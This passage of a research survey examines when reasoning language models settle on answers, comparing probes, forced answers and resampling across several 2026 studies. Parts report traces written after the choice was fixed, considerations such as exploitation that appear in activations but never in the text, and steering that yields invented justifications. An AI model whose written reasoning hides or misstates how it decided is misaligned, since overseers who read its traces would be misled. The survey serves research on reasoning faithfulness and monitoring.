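*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* compared forced answers with resampled continuations on mathematics problems. It took 379 points at which a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the correct answer when forced, and continued four times from each. At 348 of them, all four continuations ended with the same answer, so the two measures usually agreed. But at the 12 points where the original trace had gone on to a wrong answer, only 47.9 per cent of new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98 per cent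 at the other points. Only resampling showed which of the forced answers were insecure.

The study looked only at points where the forced answer was correct, and models may give up wrong answers more easily. In *VERS*, a model that continued reasoning after giving the same answer four times in a row was right on about 53 per cent of questions, 13.7 percentage points more than if it had returned that answer. Repeating an answer four times therefore did not guarantee that the model had finished choosing.

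### Measuring an answer trajectory

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, define several measures of how a trajectory changes. The index of the last switch is the last step after which the answer changes:

$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

If the answer never changes, they set $t^* = -1$. The number of switches adds up all the changes, with the square brackets equal to 1 when the answer changes and 0 when it does not:

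$$\text{switches} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} [A_i \neq A_{i+1}]$$

They also count brief flips, in which the answer changes for up to three steps and then returns to what it was. They regard most flips as noise, so they smooth the trajectory with a rule called hold-for-$k$. The rule accepts a new answer only once it has appeared $k$ times in a row, and keeps the previous answer until then:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } A_i = A_{i-1} = \cdots = A_{i-k+1} \\ \tilde{A}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

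Suppose a model chooses among four suppliers, and its forced answers from step 0 to step 8 are C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D. If the smoothed trajectory starts from the first answer, hold-for-2 gives the bottom row.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| After hold-for-2 | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |

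The raw trajectory switches three times, from C to B, back to C, and then to D. The last switch comes after step 4, so $t^* = 4$ and the model first gives its final answer at step 5. Smoothing removes the one brief flip, the single B, and leaves only the switch from C to D. It dates that switch one step late because the rule requires a second D.

Other studies would date the same choice differently. *VERS* requires four identical answers in a row. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first correct forced answer, while *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* requires the answer to be correct at that point and at every later one.

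| Rule for dating the choice | If D is correct | If C is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Last switch, raw | Step 5 | Step 5 |
| Last switch, hold-for-2 | Step 6 | Step 6 |
| Four equal answers in a row | Step 8 | Step 8 |
| First correct forced answer | Step 5 | Step 0 |
| Correct from then on | Step 5 | Never |

If C is correct, *Drop the Act* puts the commitment at step 0, although the model goes on to choose D. That may suit the paper's purpose, which is to measure how long a model keeps writing after it could have given the right answer, but it doesn't show when the model made its choice. Both rules that refer to a correct answer also fail where there isn't one, as with most choices of supplier. Bogdan and colleagues use another rule, which needs no correct answer and considers a model to have converged when it gives the same answer in more than 98 per cent of continuations. A researcher cannot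 work out that percentage from forced answers.

### Trajectories on four kinds of task

Datta and colleagues applied forced answering to four models in the Qwen3 family, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. They used four kinds of task:

- Multiple-choice questions with four options.
- Mathematics problems whose answer is a single number.
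- Questions for which the model had to write a search query. Datta and colleagues converted each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two queries as the same answer if the cosine similarity of their lists (1 for lists that point in the same direction) was at least 0.9.
- Requests for which the model had to pick one tool from a list.

They collected 1,000 traces for each kind of task except mathematics, where they collected 500. The table below gives the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for raw trajectories and the second for smoothed ones.

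| Task | Traces with no switch | Switches per trace | Brief flips per trace | Tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% / 67.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 2.02 | 555 / 867 |
| Mathematics | 19.4% / 23.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 3.40 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 0.26 | 148 / 107 |
| Tool selection | 97.7% / 98.8% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.14 | 647 / 856 |

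Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32 per cent of questions and wrote about 760 tokens after the last switch. Both figures seem to come from smoothed trajectories. With the four tasks weighted equally, the answer changes in 43 per cent of the raw trajectories, and about 550 tokens follow the last switch. Smoothing makes the model look more decisive because it removes some changes of answer and makes the last one appear earlier.

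The token averages evidently exclude traces without a switch, since the formula would count all of their text as coming after the decision. The 856-token average for tool selection therefore covers only about a dozen of 1,000 traces, but it seems to have the same weight in the 760 figure as the averages for the other tasks.

On multiple-choice questions, every model gave the same forced answer from start to finish in at least half of its traces. On mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B changed its forced answer about 13 times per trace, and kept a single answer throughout in 10 per cent of traces or fewer. Stopping Qwen3-4B before it had written anything lowered its accuracy by about 15 percentage points on multiple choice and 60 on mathematics. This fits the argument of Korbak and his co-authors that a model has to do part of a long calculation in its text.

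The pattern also held on harder tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, the answer never changed in 39.2 per cent of raw trajectories, although the model answered only 5.2 per cent of questions correctly. So on at least a third of the questions, the model kept the same wrong answer throughout, which means a stable forced answer is not a sign that it has found a good option.

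Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the current answer would be the final one, and stopped the model when the probe's confidence was high enough. On multiple-choice questions, this shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 483 tokens per question, more than a third, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. So the text after the last change of answer is often unnecessary for the answer.

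It is less clear that the text after the last switch is only explanation, as the study's title suggests. A researcher can identify the last switch only from the complete trace. If a model settles on C, then checks D, E and F and finds nothing better, its last switch comes before the checks, even if one of them could have changed its choice. Caplin and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with participants who kept looking at sums without finding one to switch to. Resampling from the last switch would help, because if the checks still mattered, some continuations would end on a different option.

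Tool selection looks most like choosing a supplier, since the model picks one item from a list, and the answers in this task hardly ever changed. The simplest explanation is that the right tool is usually obvious from the request. The model may also have compared the tools before it wrote anything. In either case, these trajectories provide no evidence of search order, just as rounds without a switch provided none in the experiment by Caplin and colleagues. A researcher who wants informative trajectories needs options that take some work to evaluate.

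### Testing for sequential search

The conditions that Caplin and Dean set out for people apply to any record of provisional choices, so a researcher could test them on answer trajectories. No study appears to have done this with a language model. Datta and colleagues count switches but do not check whether the switches are consistent with one another.

The easiest version would reuse the sums of money written in words, because the researcher knows what each option is worth. If the model searches sequentially and remembers what it has found, its forced answers should never fall in value. In the trace about the six suppliers, worth 52, 61, 74, 58, 88 and 72, forced answers of A, A, A, B, C, C, C, C, C from step 0 to step 8 would meet this condition, since the values rise from 52 to 61 to 74. They would also match the text, which evaluates A, B and C in sentences 2, 3 and 4. If the forced answer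 were C from the start, the condition would hold trivially, and the written evaluations of A and B could not have led the model to C. If the model began with E and then moved to C, the value would fall from 88 to 74, violating the condition.

When the values are unknown, the researcher can look for cycles among the switches. In the trajectory C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D, the model switches from C to B and back, so the trajectory fails the condition for sequential search. After hold-for-2 smoothing, only the switch from C to D remains and the trajectory passes. Smoothing removes evidence that could count against the theory, so a researcher should run this test on raw trajectories.

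Some of the violations will still be noise. On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded the option with the highest probability, so their brief flips did not come from randomly sampling the answer. But if C has a probability of 41 per cent and B 40 per cent, one unimportant sentence can reverse their order. The researcher could count a switch only when the new option leads by a clear margin, chosen before looking at the results.

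She could then report the share of selections that fit the condition, as Caplin and colleagues did. The nine forced answers above contain four selections (C, B, C and D), and dropping B makes the rest consistent, so the share is three in four. She would also need to compare the model with simulated choosers that switch equally often but at random, because a trajectory with only one switch is unlikely to violate the condition.

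A model's search can vary between traces for the same question. Caplin and Dean have a version of their theory for this case, in which each menu leads to a probability distribution over sequences of provisional choices. One set of values still has to explain all the sequences. If the model switches from B to C in some traces and from C to B in others, it fails the test even if no single trace contains a cycle.

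The researcher could also test satisficing by running the model on several overlapping menus and looking for the kind of contradictions Caplin and Dean describe.

A failure would be harder to interpret in a model than in a person, because a model has processed every option before it writes its first word. It may start with a rough estimate of each option and improve them as it writes. If it first overrates B and then corrects itself, the forced answer may go from C to B and back, even though the model has behaved sensibly. The failure would rule out a search in which each option gets a fixed value once the model has examined it, but it would leave open whether the model was comparing all the options from the start.

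## When during the reasoning the choice is fixed

A model that has read every option before it writes its first word may already favour one of them. If the trace records the search, the model should settle on supplier C at about the point where it writes that C is good enough, but if the trace was written to fit the choice, the model should settle on C earlier, perhaps before it writes anything. Studies of various models and tasks have placed the choice anywhere from before the first word to the last few sentences. Some of that variation reflects real differences between models and tasks, and some comes from different definitions of a fixed choice.

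### Three senses of a fixed choice

At a given point in a trace, a choice may be fixed in any of these senses:

- Decodable: a probe can read the coming choice from the model's activations at that point.
- Given if forced: the model names its eventual choice if a researcher cuts the trace there and makes it answer.
- Stable under continuation: nearly all resampled continuations from that point end at the same option.

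Suppose the model in the earlier example again evaluates A, B, C and D and takes C in sentence 7. A researcher has trained a probe on many similar questions, and it predicts the final choice from the activations at the end of a new question with 70 per cent accuracy. When she cuts this trace after each sentence and forces an answer, the model answers C from sentence 4 onwards. But when she lets it continue from sentence 4, half of the continuations consider E and choose it. Only after sentence 7, "I'll take C", do nearly all of them end at C. The choice of C was therefore decodable, with some error, before the first sentence, was the forced answer from sentence 4, and was stable from sentence 7.

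The probe's 70 per cent accuracy is an average over many questions, so it does not show that the model had already made its choice on this one. The probe may also have learned that this model usually picks the cheapest supplier, which would let it predict the choice from the question even if the model had not yet decided.

### Easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* used three methods to track the answer at successive points in reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. A probe predicted the final answer from the model's activations, and forced answering made the model answer at that point. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and named the option the text pointed to, or declined if the text did not yet point to one.

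A probe trained on a single token's activations did little better than chance, probably because the signal appears at different tokens in different traces. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's activations and combines them.

The experiments used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux, a cleaned version of MMLU, mostly has questions a model can answer from memory, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, but Gemini could name the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three readings started near chance and improved together.

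The researchers measured the difference by comparing how fast each reading became more accurate as the trace went on. In the table, a value near zero means that the probe (or the forced answer) gained accuracy at about the same rate as Gemini's reading.

| Model | Questions | Probe compared with Gemini | Forced answer compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
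| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the hard questions, the gap almost disappears for DeepSeek-R1 but only halves for GPT-OSS-120B, so hard questions do not produce honest traces in both models. The measure also compares rates of improvement, so it would be zero for a probe that stayed a fixed distance ahead of the text. On GPQA the probe and the forced answers did stay somewhat ahead. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA as soon as the probe was 80 per cent confident, and taking the probe's answer, kept 97 per cent of the model's accuracy and saved half of its tokens.

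How easy a question is depends on the model. The researchers gave the same MMLU questions to smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, and the probe's accuracy at the start of the reasoning fell as the models got smaller. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy was near chance at the start and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

One study also tested whether remarks such as "Wait" go with real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. In these responses, 2.0 per cent of steps contained reconsideration, backtracking or a sudden realisation, compared with 4.5 per cent in the others. This ratio of about two to one is weaker than the abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's reading shifts considerably.

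The timing of remarks such as "Wait" relative to shifts in the probe's reading was inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times. This pattern did not appear on GPQA, and in GPT-OSS-120B the remarks tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed with the number of steps in the window. A "Wait" is therefore modest evidence that the model is unsure somewhere in the response, but it does not show when the model's leaning changed.

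One question asked DeepSeek-R1 what people meant by the term "New World Order". Before the model wrote anything, the probe's confidence in option B was above 90 per cent. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. A coder would record an exhaustive search with two full repeats.

The other question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's top prediction was at first the answer that is correct for Python 2, and its reading for that answer passed 90 per cent after the model had discussed each option. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the two versions, and the text and the probe's prediction both switched to another answer, so in this case the text is a good guide to when the choice changed.

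### Choices readable before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a probe to look for the model's answer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of which had special training in long reasoning. The questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, each had two possible answers. The probe was the difference between the average activations from runs that ended in yes and those from runs that ended in no.

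They scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random question that ended in yes above a random one that ended in no. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The results for Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two Gemma models, show a clear pattern.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
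| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance where reasoning hardly affected accuracy. It did worst on the logic task, where reasoning helped most, and scored only 0.69 to 0.78 for the other four models.

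Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding the yes-minus-no difference to the activations at every token after the prompt. This flipped more answers than adding a random direction of the same size. Some of the traces with flipped answers contained invented facts, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others the facts were right but the conclusion did not follow from them.

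These results show that the direction influences the answer, but not that the model had fixed its answer before reasoning. The researchers were still steering when the model wrote its answer, so they may simply have pushed it towards one word. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer as a future test. They also tried the method on one model trained in long reasoning, where the probe had some success but steering rarely changed the answer.

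In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), steering had more effect on models with such training. The paper studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool (an external function such as a weather service). On two test sets, When2Call and BFCL, a probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning with an AUC above 0.90, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set. The probe's accuracy dipped about 5 per cent of the way into the trace and was close to perfect by the end. Its prediction before the trace matched its prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time, so the decision may have changed in up to one case in five.

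At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and whether it pushed towards or away from tool calls. Steering with an unrelated direction, which separates true statements from false ones, flipped none. In Qwen3-4B, the same steering flipped more decisions when the model reasoned first. On When2Call, for example, it produced unwanted tool calls in 62 per cent of cases with reasoning and 29 per cent without. We would not expect so large a difference if the model had fixed its decision before the trace. One explanation is that steering alters each sentence of the trace a little, and the altered sentences add to the effect.

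Two other language models compared the steered traces with the originals. Steering pushed Qwen3-4B into a tool call in 62 When2Call cases, and the two judges classified 58 of them the same way. They judged that 53 of the traces contained invented facts, default values or user wishes, and that in the other 5 the model noted an obstacle and then dismissed it. In one case, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

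Steering in the other direction changed the reasoning more visibly. In 18 of the 27 classified cases where Qwen3-4B gave up a tool call on the same test set, the reasoning contained much more hedging than the original, so a reader might have noticed a change.

The early readings are less informative than they look because the prompt lists the available tools, and when that list is empty, as it sometimes is, anyone could predict that the model will not call one. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not report how well the prompt's words alone predict the decision, so their probe may partly detect that no tool suits the request. Once a model has detected this, it may have little left to decide, which would also explain why forced answers hardly ever changed when Qwen3 models picked a tool from a list.

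### A jump in the middle of the trace

Forced answers can place the choice more exactly than a reading before the trace. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 (the 26-billion-parameter version) after every sentence. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. If $p_i$ is the probability of the model's most likely answer when it has to answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this probability most:

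$$i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n} \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every trace has a largest rise in confidence, so finding a boundary does not show that it is sharp. But in 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on one of the mathematics sets, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is evidence of a sharp boundary. Most of the forced answers also had a confidence close to either the level without any reasoning or the level after the whole trace.

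The position of the boundary varied more between model families than between tasks. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. Before comparing tasks, Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where the model was wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by at least 0.5. This removed the easy questions, on which the answer is available from the start, so the result does not necessarily conflict with the large effect of difficulty in *Reasoning Theater*.

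Before the boundary, the models often gave a different answer with high confidence and later dropped it. Scalena and colleagues call these answers mid-guesses, and they are the closest match in this work to Caplin and Dean's provisional choices. In gpt-oss-20b, traces with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens compared with 306). Separate traces for the same problem also tended to share mid-guesses. Of all the mid-guesses that occurred in either of two traces, typically 71 per cent occurred in both. So the candidate answers this model passes through seem to depend largely on the problem, even though its wording varies between traces.

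Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on the harder mathematics set and forced a new answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives when the changes come before the boundary | Answer survives when the changes come after it |
|---|---|---|
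| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the later text has some influence, because changing half of its numbers altered 28 per cent of the answers. The comparison is also somewhat biased towards finding that the earlier text matters more. When the researchers changed the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover. When they changed the later numbers, the model could still read the intact calculation above.

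A step can also look useless because a nearby step contains the same information. In the addition problems of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Olmo-3-7B often wrote down a carried digit in one sentence and used it in the next. Blocking attention to the second sentence did no more damage than blocking a random sentence, but blocking both did significantly more damage than blocking a random pair. A test that removes one sentence at a time would have shown neither to be necessary.

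Scalena and colleagues describe the boundary as the point from which the model would give its final answer if forced. They note that the words that force an answer may push the model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. The text after the boundary, like the text after a last switch, may include checks that could have changed the answer.

### Choices that settle late

The choices studied so far are answers to questions or decisions about tools. In Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against a fixed opponent. In each round, each player cooperates or defects, and they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The model was given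 the payoffs and the last ten rounds, but not the type of opponent.

After every sentence of the trace, the researchers forced the model to give two answers, one about the opponent's type and one about its own next move. This separates the model's belief about the opponent from the choice that belief informs. They ran 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents. The table shows the median point at which the belief settled at its final value, and how often the model identified the opponent correctly when forced to answer before and after reasoning.

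| Opponent | Belief settles at | Right before reasoning | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 29% of the trace | 91% | 96% |
| Always cooperates | 40% | 2% | 88% |
| Chooses at random | 67% | 0% | 26% |
| Cooperates until the model defects once, then always defects | 82% | 10% | 21% |
| Copies the model's previous move | 88% | 49% | 51% |

The move settled much later, at a median of 98 per cent of the way through the trace. For every opponent, changes in belief also predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse. We would expect this if the model first works out who it is playing and then decides what to do.

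The 98 per cent figure needs care because Tirapongprasert and colleagues don't state how far the probability may drift from its final value and still count as settled. In a round they describe in detail, against the opponent who always cooperates, the belief settled around sentence 34, near the middle of the trace. About five sentences later the forced move turned to defection and stayed there until the end. Dating the move by its last switch would place it soon after the midpoint. The 98 per cent may therefore partly reflect small movements in the probability after the move had stopped changing. The finding that belief comes before action is better supported, since it rests on a comparison within each trace.

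When the model was forced to answer partway through a trace, its answer was often unstable. Of the rounds against the copying opponent that ended with the wrong identification, 94.6 per cent had reached the right one earlier. Reasoning also lowered the average probability of the best move in these games from 0.71 to 0.35, so the model would have done better by acting on its first impression.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas that the model never wrote down. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates, from the activations at any layer, which words the model is becoming more likely to write. In one round, the word "exploit" appeared in the lens's readings 605 tokens before the model wrote it. Words about punishment appeared in the readings but nowhere in the trace in 71 per cent of rounds, and words about exploitation did so in 74 per cent.

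These readings are only suggestive. The researchers kept the top 20 words at every token, so each idea had many chances to appear, and they did not test whether removing an idea changed the move. Still, readings about exploitation were rarest against the opponent that always defects, which nobody can exploit, and more common against the random and always-cooperating opponents. So the readings do seem to depend on the game. If they reflect real considerations, a trace can leave out some of what the model weighs even when the model is still making its choice as it writes.

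*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports a similar result using a different method. Qwen3-8B read a conversation among several people and decided whether to join in or stay silent. Mendi and Bent compared probes with a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt, a control missing from the work on tool calls. Before the reasoning, the probe had an AUC of 0.664 and the classifier 0.631, a difference well within the margin of error. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

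The probing method can detect an early decision when there is one, so a weak probe does not explain the low early score. The researchers also trained a version of the same model to decide immediately, without reasoning. In that version, a probe at the same position reached 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the words alone.

The high score at the end is harder to interpret because the activations by then contain information about the reasoning the model has written. Mendi and Bent warn that the probe may simply be detecting that text. They describe probes only at the start and end of the trace, so the results show that the decision formed somewhere in between, but not where.

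Mendi and Bent's experiments also show a problem with forced answering. When Qwen3-8B had to decide without any reasoning, it spoke in 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Interrupting the reasoning seems to push the model back towards its default of always speaking, whatever the reasoning contained. An early forced answer could therefore reflect this default instead of a provisional choice, which would make the model seem to decide later than it did. After allowing for this effect, Mendi and Bent still found that the content of the reasoning had a modest influence on the decision.

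### Decodable but not committed

The evidence for early fixing relies heavily on probes. A probe may be able to read an answer from the activations because the model leans towards it, but the model could still change its answer. Similarly, it may be easy to predict that a shopper who likes flat B as she walks in will choose it, even though she has not yet ruled out flat C.

Cox and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this objection, although they draw a different conclusion from it. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and altered the reasoning. Replacing it with three dots changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly did not need the text to reach their answers. Replacing it with reasoning that argued for the wrong answer changed more than half of the answers on the anachronism task, for every model.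 This is one of the two tasks on which the probes could read the answer almost perfectly in advance.

Cox and colleagues use the first result to test whether the answer came before the reasoning, and treat whether the answer can be overridden as a separate question. That is reasonable for their purpose. The second result matters more for dating the end of a search, because a choice that a few sentences can reverse is still open in an important sense. But the researchers supplied the misleading sentences. If the model would never have written anything like them, its choice could stay the same throughout its own reasoning and still change when someone else inserts such sentences.

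The Python question supports the same point without any interference, since the probe was over 90 per cent confident in one answer before the model reasoned its way to another.

The answer a probe reads from a model's activations may also differ from the one the model would give if forced to answer at that point. In the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe became better at predicting the final answer as the trace went on, while the forced answers hardly improved. *Reasoning Theater* suggests that small models may respond poorly to the unusual prompt that forces an answer. If so, forced answering makes their choices seem to come later than they do. Another possible explanation is that the activations contained clues to the final answer that the model had not yet used.

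Researchers can sometimes read information from a model's activations without finding anything it controls. In the addition problems, probes could read the carried digits from Olmo-3-7B's activations, but three methods of changing those digits internally failed to change the answer as arithmetic requires. The most direct method, copying activations from a problem with the opposite carry, produced the expected sum in none of 64 cases. The researchers may have intervened in the wrong place, and a carried digit is an intermediate result rather than a choice.

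None of the studies of early or late fixing described here resampled its traces, which would have taken a lot of compute. Claims that a model has settled on an answer therefore rest mostly on answers that can be decoded or forced partway through the trace. The best evidence on stability comes from smaller studies. In one, resampled continuations usually kept a correct forced answer, but lost it about half the time when the original trace had gone wrong.

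### Why the dates differ

| Study | Models | Choice | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning Theater* | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B | One of four answers | Probe, forced answers, second model reading the text | Readable from the start on MMLU, gradually on GPQA |
| Cox and colleagues | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 | Yes or no | Probe before reasoning, steering | AUC of 0.99 or more on two tasks, 0.69 to 0.88 on logic |
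| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, GLM-Z1-9B | Call a tool or not | Probes along the trace, steering | AUC above 0.90 before reasoning |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 | Answers in maths, logic and science | Forced answer after each sentence | Boundary at 13–23% (Gemma 4) or 43–68% (gpt-oss-20b) |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 | Cooperate or defect | Forced answers after each sentence | Belief at 29–88%, move at 98% |
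| Mendi and Bent | Qwen3-8B | Speak or stay silent | Probes before and after reasoning | AUC of 0.66 before, 0.98 after |

Most of the disagreement fits the idea that the choice is readable at once, before the text is written, when the model can tell what to choose from the question alone, and forms as the model writes when it has to work something out. Difficulty depends on what the model already knows, so a question that DeepSeek-R1 answers from memory takes the 1.5-billion-parameter version most of a trace. The best evidence comes from comparisons within one study, such as MMLU against GPQA or anachronisms against logic, because the model and method stay the same.

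The type of choice seems to matter less than it first appears. Calling a tool and joining a conversation are both decisions about whether to act, but only the decision to call a tool was readable before the reasoning. This is probably because the request and the list of tools often settle that decision, whereas joining a conversation requires the model to notice that someone has made a mistake or lacks a fact. The Prisoner's Dilemma requires the model to identify its opponent and then calculate the best reply. Most of these tasks also have a right or best answer, unlike choosing among several acceptable suppliers or solving a puzzle with several solutions, where a model could settle on any of them.

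The estimate of when the choice is fixed also depends on the method. Probes tend to give early estimates, because a leaning can register as an answer and because they can pick up features of the question. Forced answers can give late estimates if the model falls back on a habit when interrupted, and a strict rule for when a probability has settled makes the estimates later still. The 98 per cent figure for the Prisoner's Dilemma move and the early readings for tool calls come from different models, tasks, methods and definitions, so nobody can attribute the gap between them to any one of these. Running all the methods on the same traces, as *Reasoning Theater* did with two of them and a reader of the text, would be much more informative.

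### Dating the end of a search from the text

When a model can answer a question at sight, the point where its trace commits to an answer is a poor guide to when it stopped searching. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 could have stopped after about a third of its tokens, on average, and kept 97 per cent of its accuracy. If it were choosing among suppliers on price alone, with the prices listed in the question, a trace that went through them one by one might well be the same kind of text as its three passes through the options for "New World Order".

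The written commitment is more useful when the model has to calculate each supplier's value, because evidence from hard questions suggests that the text and the choice then develop together. Even so, the first written acceptance, such as "C would do", may record a provisional choice that the model later drops. Models abandoned confident intermediate guesses in mathematics and correct identifications of their opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

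A researcher can test whether the choice was fixed before the reasoning began by forcing the model to answer before it writes its first sentence. If this early answer usually matches the final choice, the trace cannot show when the model made the choice, since the model could already name the option before writing about any of them. She should check that the early answer is not just a habit, for example by changing which supplier is best and seeing whether the answer changes too. She should also test how well the wording of the question alone predicts the choice, so that she does not mistake an obvious question for an early decision.

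If the early answer differs from the final one, she can look for the point where the forced answer becomes C and the point where nearly all continuations end at C. Resampling is practical for a trace of eight sentences. In the example at the start of this section, she could then report that the model settled on C between sentences 4 and 7. That is less precise than citing the sentence "I'll take C", but it does not depend on what the model wrote about its own choice.

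## Whether options are considered in the written order, or considered unwritten

A researcher who has established that a model settled on supplier C between sentences 4 and 7 of its trace still does not know how the model searched. The trace evaluates A, B, C and D in that order and does not mention E or F. The model may have compared the suppliers in another order, or all together, and it may have rejected E without writing about it.

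A researcher who knows what a chooser counts as good enough can learn something about search order from the chooser's answers. Simon's chess player will take any move that forces mate, so when there are several, the one he plays is probably the first one he found. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave language models puzzles that also have several acceptable solutions.

### Puzzles with several right answers

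In the main set of puzzles, five entities, E1 to E5, must each take a different one of five values, V1 to V5. A list of facts such as "E1 is not in V2" leaves exactly two, four or six solutions. Hou and Tang gave 72 of these puzzles to Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B and gpt-oss-20b and told the models that any solution would do. They repeated some of the tests with the larger gpt-oss-120b. They also took 48 puzzles from ZebraLogic, a test set of logic puzzles in ordinary language. These puzzles ask who lives in which house, and Hou and Tang removed clues until two, three or four solutions remained.

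Each model answered each puzzle 32 times and usually favoured one solution. This default made up 78 to 88 per cent of a model's valid answers when there were two solutions, and 58 to 72 per cent when there were six. If the model chose at random, the most common solution in 32 attempts would typically make up only 57 per cent of answers with two solutions and 26 per cent with six. Any two of the three main models had the same default on 63 to 81 per cent of the puzzles, when we would expect about 30 per cent if one of them chose at random.

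A model may default to one solution because it cannot find the others. To test this, Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out all but one solution. For example, if a puzzle has one solution with E1 in V1 and another with E1 in V3, adding "E1 is in V3" leaves only the second. On the main puzzles, the models then gave the required solution 95 to 100 per cent of the time on average, including solutions they had chosen in only 4 to 10 per cent of attempts without the added facts. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, success ranged from 77 to 100 per cent and was about as high for rare solutions as for defaults.

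These clues make a puzzle easier as well as pointing to a solution, so the result shows that a model can reach a rare solution with that help, but not that it considered the solution when it was free to choose. The same limit applies to the suppliers. If a researcher adds that the company must have delivery by Friday, and only E can deliver by then, the model will probably choose E whether or not it had considered E before.

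### Predicting the first solution

The models might instead be finding solutions in a regular order and reporting the first. Hou and Tang compared two such orders, both forms of depth-first search. Each search fills in one entity at a time, trying its values in the order in which the puzzle states them. If no value fits, it goes back and changes an earlier entry. It stops at the first complete solution. The two searches differ only in whether they take the entities in name order or start with the one that has the fewest possible values.

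This can affect the answer. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must each work a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Cara can't work on Wednesday. Four rotas are valid, and the two searches reach different ones.

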